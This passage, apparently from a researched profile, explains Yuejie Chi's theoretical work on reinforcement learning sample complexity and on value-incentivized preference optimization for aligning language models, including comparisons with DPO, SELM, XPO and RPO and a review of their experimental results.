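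These results favor natural policy gradient as the safer default. Li and colleagues suggest that the results also help explain the practical success of PPO and TRPO, two popular algorithms built on the same idea. But the comparison changes both the gradient and the regularization. The natural gradient alone removes the dependence on the number of states, and adding entropy regularization then makes the steady progress exponentially fast.

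### Optimism and pessimism

Most learners have no simulator. A shopkeeper who learns on the job sees only the consequences of the orders they place, and has to choose between an order that has worked well and one that might work better. Someone who has only another shop's old records cannot try any orders. According to the theory, these two learners should treat uncertainty in opposite ways.

Suppose one order size has an average long-run value of 8 over 400 trials, and another has an average of 8.5 over only four. If single results typically vary by 2, the averages are uncertain by about 0.1 and 1. An optimistic learner adds the uncertainty to each average, gets 8.1 and 9.5, and tries the second size. It gains if that size is better, and if it is worse, the new data soon correct the mistake. A pessimistic learner subtracts the uncertainty, gets 7.9 and 7.5, and stays with the first size.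 Pessimism is the better rule when learning from old records, because no new data will arrive to correct an average that is high by luck.

In 2017, Azar and colleagues used optimism in UCBVI, a model-based method for online learning whose rate was optimal only after a very long start-up period. Under their theory, a shop that restarts every 10 days would need on the order of 10 billion restarts to get past that period. Chen and three co-authors, not including Chi, later proved that MVP, a different optimistic method, is optimal from the first restart. MVP updates its model only when the number of visits to a pair reaches a power of two. Chi and colleagues note that MVP needs the same amount of data as a learner with a simulator would in the same setting.

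For old records, the main result comes from *Settling the Sample Complexity of Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024), by Li, Shi, Chen, Chi and Wei. Their method estimates a model from the records and plans in it, but subtracts a penalty from the value of each pair. The penalty is larger for pairs with few records or highly variable outcomes. The number of records it needs is of order

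S C* / ((1−γ)³ε²),

and no method can do better in general. C* compares the records with the best policy. For each pair, one divides how often the best policy would visit it by how often it occurs in the records, and C* is the largest of these ratios. If the previous shopkeeper already followed the best policy, C* is 1 and the formula gives 100,000 records for γ = 0.9 and an error of 1. That is a tenth of what the simulator-based learner needed, although the error is now an average over starting states. If some essential order appears 20 times less often than it should, the number rises to 2 million.

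The records therefore need to cover only what a good shopkeeper would do. Earlier theory often required them to cover every possible policy, which historical data rarely do. But if the records never include an order that the best policy depends on, C* is infinite and the guarantee no longer applies. The user can run the method without knowing C*, but cannot compute C* from the records without knowing the best policy. The user therefore cannot tell from the theorem whether a particular dataset is large enough.

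### When the environment changes

A policy can also fail when the world differs from the simulator it was trained in. For example, customers may buy less next year than the records suggest. Distributionally robust reinforcement learning looks for the policy with the best worst-case value over all environments within some distance σ of the simulated one. This seems harder, so one might expect it to need more data.

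Shi, Li, Wei, Chen, Matthieu Geist and Chi found in *The Curious Price of Distributional Robustness* (2023) that the answer depends on how one measures distance. Under total variation, σ is the largest amount by which the probability of any event may change. The required number of samples is then of order

SA / ((1−γ)² max{1−γ, σ} ε²),

and a matching lower bound shows that this is the best possible. When σ is at most 1−γ, the cost is the same as for ordinary learning. When σ is larger, the cost falls. With γ = 0.9, an error of 1 and σ = 0.5, the shopkeeper needs about 200,000 samples instead of 1 million.

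Learning a robust policy takes less data here because a strong adversary makes the future matter less. With σ = 0.5, it can send the shop to its worst state half the time, whatever the shopkeeper orders. The best and worst states then differ in value by less than 2, whereas before they could differ by 10. Smaller differences are easier to estimate. However, a policy that prepares for such an adversary may earn less if nothing changes.

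The other measure, chi-squared distance, weighs each change in probability against the original probability. For some values of σ, robust learning under this measure needs far more data than ordinary learning. One explanation is that the adversary can make rare events much more likely. With σ = 1, for example, it can raise a probability of 0.0001 to about 0.01. That limit depends on the original probability, which takes a great many samples to estimate. Under total variation, the adversary's power does not depend on such small probabilities. The choice of distance therefore affects both how much data a robust controller needs and which kinds of change it can handle.

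### Beyond small tables

All these bounds assume that the learner can keep a separate entry for each state and action, and many also assume a simulator. The results for online learning and old records do without a simulator, as does Li and colleagues' analysis of Q-learning on a single continuous run of decisions. Their bound keeps the fourth power of the horizon but replaces the number of pairs with the inverse of how often the run visits its rarest pair. If that pair comes up once in 100,000 steps, the main term for the shop is 100 times larger than with a simulator.

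The size of the table is the more serious limitation, because the bounds grow in proportion to the number of states, and a robot's camera can produce more images than any dataset could cover. Linear function approximation replaces the table with a weighted sum of known features. The shopkeeper might describe every combination of stock and order by five quantities, such as the expected shortage and the storage cost, and learn five weights instead of 1,000 values. This is a form of low-dimensional structure, like the five tastes behind the film ratings.

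Chi lists three papers on linear models. Each one assumes that the features are given in advance and fit the problem:

- *Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning Is Feasible for Linearly Realizable MDPs with Limited Revisiting* (2021) assumes that the best policy's values are exactly linear in the features. The learner must also be able to go back to some earlier states, and the best action must be clearly better than the others. The amount of data then depends on the number of features and not on the number of states.
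- *High-probability Sample Complexities for Policy Evaluation with Linear Function Approximation* (2024) covers only the easier task of estimating the value of a fixed policy.
- *Sample Complexity of Offline Distributionally Robust Linear Markov Decision Processes* (2024) combines old records with a changed environment, and assumes that the environment itself has a linear form.

These papers only partly answer the objection, because modern systems learn their own features with neural networks. Chen and colleagues deal mainly with tables in their monograph. They argue that understanding the limits for tables is an indispensable first step, and they acknowledge that sharp and complete results exist only for relatively basic settings. The tutorial lists online learning with discounted rewards among the tabular problems that remain open, although theorists have solved the version with a fixed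 number of steps.

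## Learning from human preferences without measuring uncertainty

Language models fall well outside those theorems, because no table could list every prompt and every answer. They also learn from a weaker signal than a shopkeeper's daily profit, since people usually report only which of two answers they prefer. In her alignment work, Chi has looked for a way to apply optimism and pessimism under these conditions.

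### From choices to rewards

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) starts with a reference model that has already learned from example answers. Annotators then see two answers to the same prompt and choose one. The usual assumption, called the Bradley-Terry model, is that each answer y to a prompt x has a hidden reward r(x, y), and that

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), with σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ).

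An answer whose reward is one point higher wins 73% of the time, and one that is two points ahead wins 88%. RLHF first finds the rewards that make the recorded choices most likely. It then trains the language model to earn high rewards, minus a penalty of β times the KL divergence, which measures how far the model's answer probabilities have moved from those of the reference model. The policy π that does best under this rule has a simple formula:

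π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. If β is 1, an extra point of reward multiplies an answer's odds against another answer by about 2.7. If β is 0.1, it multiplies them by about 22,000.

Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses this formula in reverse. Solving it for the reward gives β log(π/π_ref), plus a term that is the same for every answer to the prompt. The Bradley-Terry model depends only on differences between rewards, so the shared term cancels. No separate reward model is needed, and training minimizes

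L_DPO(π) = −Σ log σ(β log [π(y₊|x)/π_ref(y₊|x)] − β log [π(y₋|x)/π_ref(y₋|x)]),

where y₊ is the chosen answer and y₋ the rejected one.

Neither method accounts for uncertainty in the rewards. *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the danger with three answers, a, b and c, whose true rewards are 1, 0.5 and 0. The data contain only one comparison, in which a was preferred to b. The DPO loss reaches its minimum once b has probability zero, however the model divides the rest between a and c. A model that gives c, the worst answer, half the time therefore has the same loss as one that always gives a.

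A pessimistic learner would lower its estimate of c because nobody has compared c with anything. In the shop, it did this by subtracting an uncertainty computed from the number of trials. Confidence intervals are extremely hard to construct for a neural network. Some researchers train several reward models and treat their disagreement as a measure of uncertainty, but this multiplies the computation.

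### Adding the best achievable value

Value-incentivized preference optimization (VPO) avoids confidence intervals altogether. Cen, Mei and colleagues (2024), in *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization*, presented it at the 2025 ICLR conference. Three of the nine authors, including Cen and Chi, were then at Carnegie Mellon, and the other six were at Google. They build on an idea that Kumar and Becker had published in 1982 for controlling unknown systems: bias the estimate itself toward a high value. The VPO estimate of the reward is the r that minimizes

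ℓ(r) − sign · α · J*(r).

Here ℓ(r) measures how badly r explains the recorded choices, and J*(r) is the highest value, after the KL penalty, that any policy could achieve if r were correct. α sets the strength of the bias. The sign is +1 when the model can collect new comparisons, which makes the estimate optimistic, and −1 when the dataset is fixed, which makes it pessimistic.

The term ℓ accounts for uncertainty. If 400 comparisons involve an answer, raising its estimated reward makes many of them look unlikely, so ℓ rises steeply. If only four do, the same increase raises ℓ only a little. In a rough calculation for nearly even choices, the same bias moves the second estimate about a hundred times as far as the first. The bias therefore mainly affects rewards that the data leave uncertain.

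The Bradley-Terry model creates one difficulty. Suppose two answers have rewards 2 and 1. Rewards of 7 and 6 predict exactly the same choices, because the difference is still 1, but they raise J* by 5. An optimistic learner could therefore add an ever larger constant to every reward and improve its objective without limit, while learning nothing. Cen and colleagues rule this out by calibrating the rewards. They fix a calibration policy π_cal and require that

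E[r(x, y)] = 0 for answers y drawn from π_cal,

averaged over prompts. If π_cal picks the two answers equally often, both pairs of rewards become 0.5 and −0.5.

Calibration also makes the method practical. J* is a maximum over all policies, which looks expensive to compute, but for calibrated rewards it equals −β times the average of log(π/π_ref) over answers from π_cal, where π is the best policy for r. VPO can then work directly on the language model, as DPO does, by minimizing

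L_DPO(π) + sign · αβ · E[log π(y|x)], with y drawn from π_cal.

The part with π_ref drops out because training does not change it. The extra term lowers the probability of answers from π_cal in the optimistic version, which pushes the model to try others, and raises it in the pessimistic version. If π_cal always gives the preferred answer a in the three-answer example, the pessimistic loss is lowest when the model always gives a.

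Cen and colleagues prove that the pessimistic version is equivalent to a more familiar rule, which chooses the policy with the best worst-case value over all rewards that fit the data nearly as well as the best-fitting one. α controls how much worse the fit may be. This gives a theoretical reason for adjustments that other researchers had already made to DPO, such as an added term that stops the probability of preferred answers from falling.

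### The guarantees and their constants

The theorems assume that the reward is linear in known features. In the online setting, the model answers prompts for T rounds and receives one comparison in each. Its regret, the total shortfall from the best policy, grows no faster than √T up to logarithmic factors, so the average shortfall per round shrinks roughly like 1/√T. With a fixed set of N comparisons, the error is of order 1/√N. Standard bandit and offline methods that measure uncertainty explicitly have the same rates.

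The constants are less reassuring. The online bound is of order

exp(2C + C/β) · √(κdT),

where C limits the size of the reward weights and κ is the largest ratio between the probabilities of an answer under π_cal and π_ref. With C = 1, the exponential factor is about 20 when β is 1, but about 160,000 when β is 0.1. Even if κ and d are both 1, the second bound falls below T only after about 26 billion comparisons. Rewards lie between −1 and 1 in this example, so a regret of order T is possible without any learning, and until then the theorem promises almost nothing.

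Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024), in *Exploratory Preference Optimization*, criticize this dependence on β. A small β lets a model move far from its reference and find new answers, so the guarantee is weakest where exploration matters most. They also prove that ordinary online DPO can be exponentially slow when β is small. Their example has only two answers, and the reference model rarely gives the better one. With β = 0.01, their formula gives a fixed chance that DPO is still at least an eighth of a point short of the best value after 134,000 rounds. The bound for VPO is too loose to show that VPO avoids this problem.

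The offline bound has no factor that becomes very large for small β, and its exponential part is only about 2.7 when C = 1. Its weakness is that the comparisons must cover the answers of both the best policy and the policy that VPO produces, whereas the earlier theorem for a shop's old records required coverage of the best policy only. If the compared answers never differ in some feature, the coverage term can grow with N and cancel the benefit of more data.

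Both theorems also assume that training finds the exact minimum of the loss. Xie and colleagues point out that an optimistic term of this kind makes the loss nonconvex even for simple policies, and they expect the loss to become harder to minimize as β shrinks. Chi and her co-authors had proved that gradient descent reaches the solution in matrix completion, but the VPO theorems do not address whether it reaches the minimum of the VPO loss.

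### Experiments on models from 2022 and 2023

Cen and colleagues first tested VPO on small artificial problems with 10 or 50 possible answers, averaging over 50 runs. The optimistic version had slightly more regret than plain reward fitting in the first 100 rounds and less in the long run, as expected of a learner that explores early. The pessimistic version consistently had a smaller error than plain fitting.

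They ran the offline test on language models with ARC-Challenge, a set of 7,787 multiple-choice science questions. They paired each correct answer in the training questions with the wrong ones, and trained two Llama 2 chat models and Google's Flan-T5-XL on these pairs. VPO reached higher accuracy than DPO on all three models. DPO's accuracy dropped markedly after 1,000 training steps and kept falling, while VPO's held steady, which supports the claim that pessimism protects against overtraining. But the preferences came from an answer key, so the test did not include the disagreements and mistakes of human annotators.

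The first online test used TL;DR, a task of summarizing posts. A small version of Google's PaLM 2 wrote the summaries, and another PaLM 2 model chose between them in place of people. VPO's win rate varied more during training than online DPO's, but VPO did better in the end. Of the two exploration settings, the stronger did better than the weaker in direct comparisons with DPO.

The second online test allows a closer comparison with a rival method, SELM, because Cen and colleagues followed the setup that Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024) used in *Self-Exploring Language Models*. Both groups started with the same 7-billion-parameter model, gave it one round of DPO, and then ran three more rounds with feedback from PairRM, a small AI model that ranks answers. The table shows length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark in which an AI judge compares a model's answers with those of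 a stronger model. The length control corrects for the judge's bias toward long answers.

| Round | Iterated DPO | VPO | SELM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 8.01 | 8.01 | 8.01 |
| 1 | 20.53 | 22.53 | 20.52 |
| 2 | 22.12 | 21.84 | 21.84 |
| 3 | 22.19 | 22.15 | 24.25 |

VPO's best result, 22.53, is 0.34 points above DPO's best, a difference of about three prompts on a benchmark of 805. VPO reached its best result in the first round and DPO in the third, when DPO was ahead by 0.04. DPO alone achieved about 98% of VPO's improvement over the starting model. On MT-Bench, which scores conversations out of 10, the best averages were 7.62 for VPO and 7.55 for DPO.

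The SELM column suggests how much such scores vary. SELM minimizes nearly the same loss as optimistic VPO, yet the two differ by 2.1 points in the third round, about six times VPO's lead over DPO. Cen and colleagues took their DPO results from the SELM paper but left SELM out of their comparison. The AlpacaEval results therefore show that VPO works about as well as a carefully tuned DPO, but the scores are too close to show that it works better.

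### Four methods from the same month

VPO, SELM, XPO (by Xie and colleagues) and RPO (by Liu and colleagues) all appeared in May 2024. Each adds one term to DPO that raises or lowers the probability of certain answers. Cen and colleagues note that SELM, XPO and RPO amount to different choices of π_cal.

| Method | Setting | Effect of the extra term | Theory covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| VPO | Online and offline | Lowers (online) or raises (offline) answers from π_cal | Linear rewards |
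| SELM | Online | Lowers answers from the reference model | General policies |
| XPO | Online | Lowers answers from the reference model | General policies |
| RPO | Offline | Raises answers from a baseline, such as the preferred ones | General rewards |

XPO has the strongest online theory of the four. Its bound has no explicit factor of exp(1/β), but it includes exp(2R), where R is the range of the rewards. This factor is about 55 for rewards between −1 and 1. Xie and colleagues regard an exponential dependence on the reward range as inherent in the Bradley-Terry model, because an answer that is far better than another is almost always chosen, so the choices give little information about how much better it is. Their bound also includes a measure of how varied the possible policies are. This measure can be exponential in 1/β in the worst case, but they expect it to be much smaller when the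 reference model covers good answers poorly.

The algorithms also collect data differently. XPO compares an answer from the current model with one from the reference model, while VPO draws both from the current model. According to Xie and colleagues, drawing both from the current model can make XPO explore too little when β is small, even if the reference model covers the good answers. The same may be true of VPO. In a preliminary experiment, XPO matched versions of DPO without deliberate exploration while using significantly less preference data.

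The SELM paper focuses more on experiments. It reports that a very small exploration weight made SELM behave like DPO, while a large one made it too optimistic to be effective. A later version adds a guarantee, using a proof technique from Xie and colleagues. Choosing the weight is also hard in practice for online VPO, because the online theorem sets α using quantities that a user would not know, such as C. Cen and colleagues list an automatic rule for choosing α as future work.

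In the offline setting, Liu and colleagues also prove an error of order 1/√N, but their result holds for general classes of reward function and requires the data to cover only the policy that the learner hopes to match. Their theory applies to the practical loss only if the class of rewards satisfies a form of convexity, as linear rewards do. VPO is distinctive in handling both the online and offline settings with a single formula in which only the sign changes.

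### Later work on language models

Chi and her co-authors have since used the same kind of bias outside preference learning. *Incentivize without Bonus* (2025) applies it to games with several learners. A second 2025 paper, led by her student Tong Yang, develops value-incentivized actor-critic methods for online reinforcement learning in general. These methods train a policy together with an estimate of its value. A 2026 paper on two-player games with a KL penalty presents a method whose regret grows only logarithmically. VPO's objective also has a KL penalty, so it may be possible to improve its √T rate.

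Two other 2025 papers concern alignment more directly. *LoRe* personalizes language models with low-rank reward models, which can describe many people's preferences using a few shared components, as low-rank models did for film ratings. A single reward function cannot represent people who want different things, and learning a separate one for each person would need far too many comparisons. *Faster WIND* speeds up best-of-N distillation. Best-of-N sampling generates several answers and keeps the best, so every reply takes a lot of computation. Distillation trains the model to give an answer of that quality at the first attempt.

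Chi has also worked on reasoning. Two papers at the 2025 NeurIPS conference prove that transformers can learn to solve problems in several steps, and one of them covers problems longer than those in training. *On the Learning Dynamics of RLVR at the Edge of Competence*, which Chi lists for the 2026 ICML conference, combines this work with reinforcement learning and examines how learning proceeds on problems at the limit of a model's ability. In RLVR, or reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program checks whether an answer is correct, for instance the final number in a mathematics problem. No annotator has to compare answers, so the ambiguity that VPO removes by calibration does not arise.

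Chi, Harry Dong and others have also developed ways to run language models with less memory or computation, for example by compressing the stored data about earlier text or skipping parts of the network that are unnecessary for a given prompt.

### Public statements on AI

Chi gives reasons for this work in *Foundations and Applications of Generative AI*, a short introduction to her group's research. Referring to the recent successes of language and diffusion models, she writes that "fundamental understandings of such models are yet again falling far behind." She also argues that the resources needed to train and run these models hinder wider use, and that the size of the leading ones keeps "frugal entities" from deploying them. Her stated aim is to develop the algorithmic foundations of generative AI and promote its use in science and engineering. She lists VPO, LoRe and *Faster WIND* under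 alignment, and takes no position there on AI risk or regulation.

Chi gave a keynote talk titled "Regularization in the Face of Uncertainty" at the Swiss CLOCK Summit in 2025. The title plays on "optimism in the face of uncertainty," the usual name for the exploration principle.
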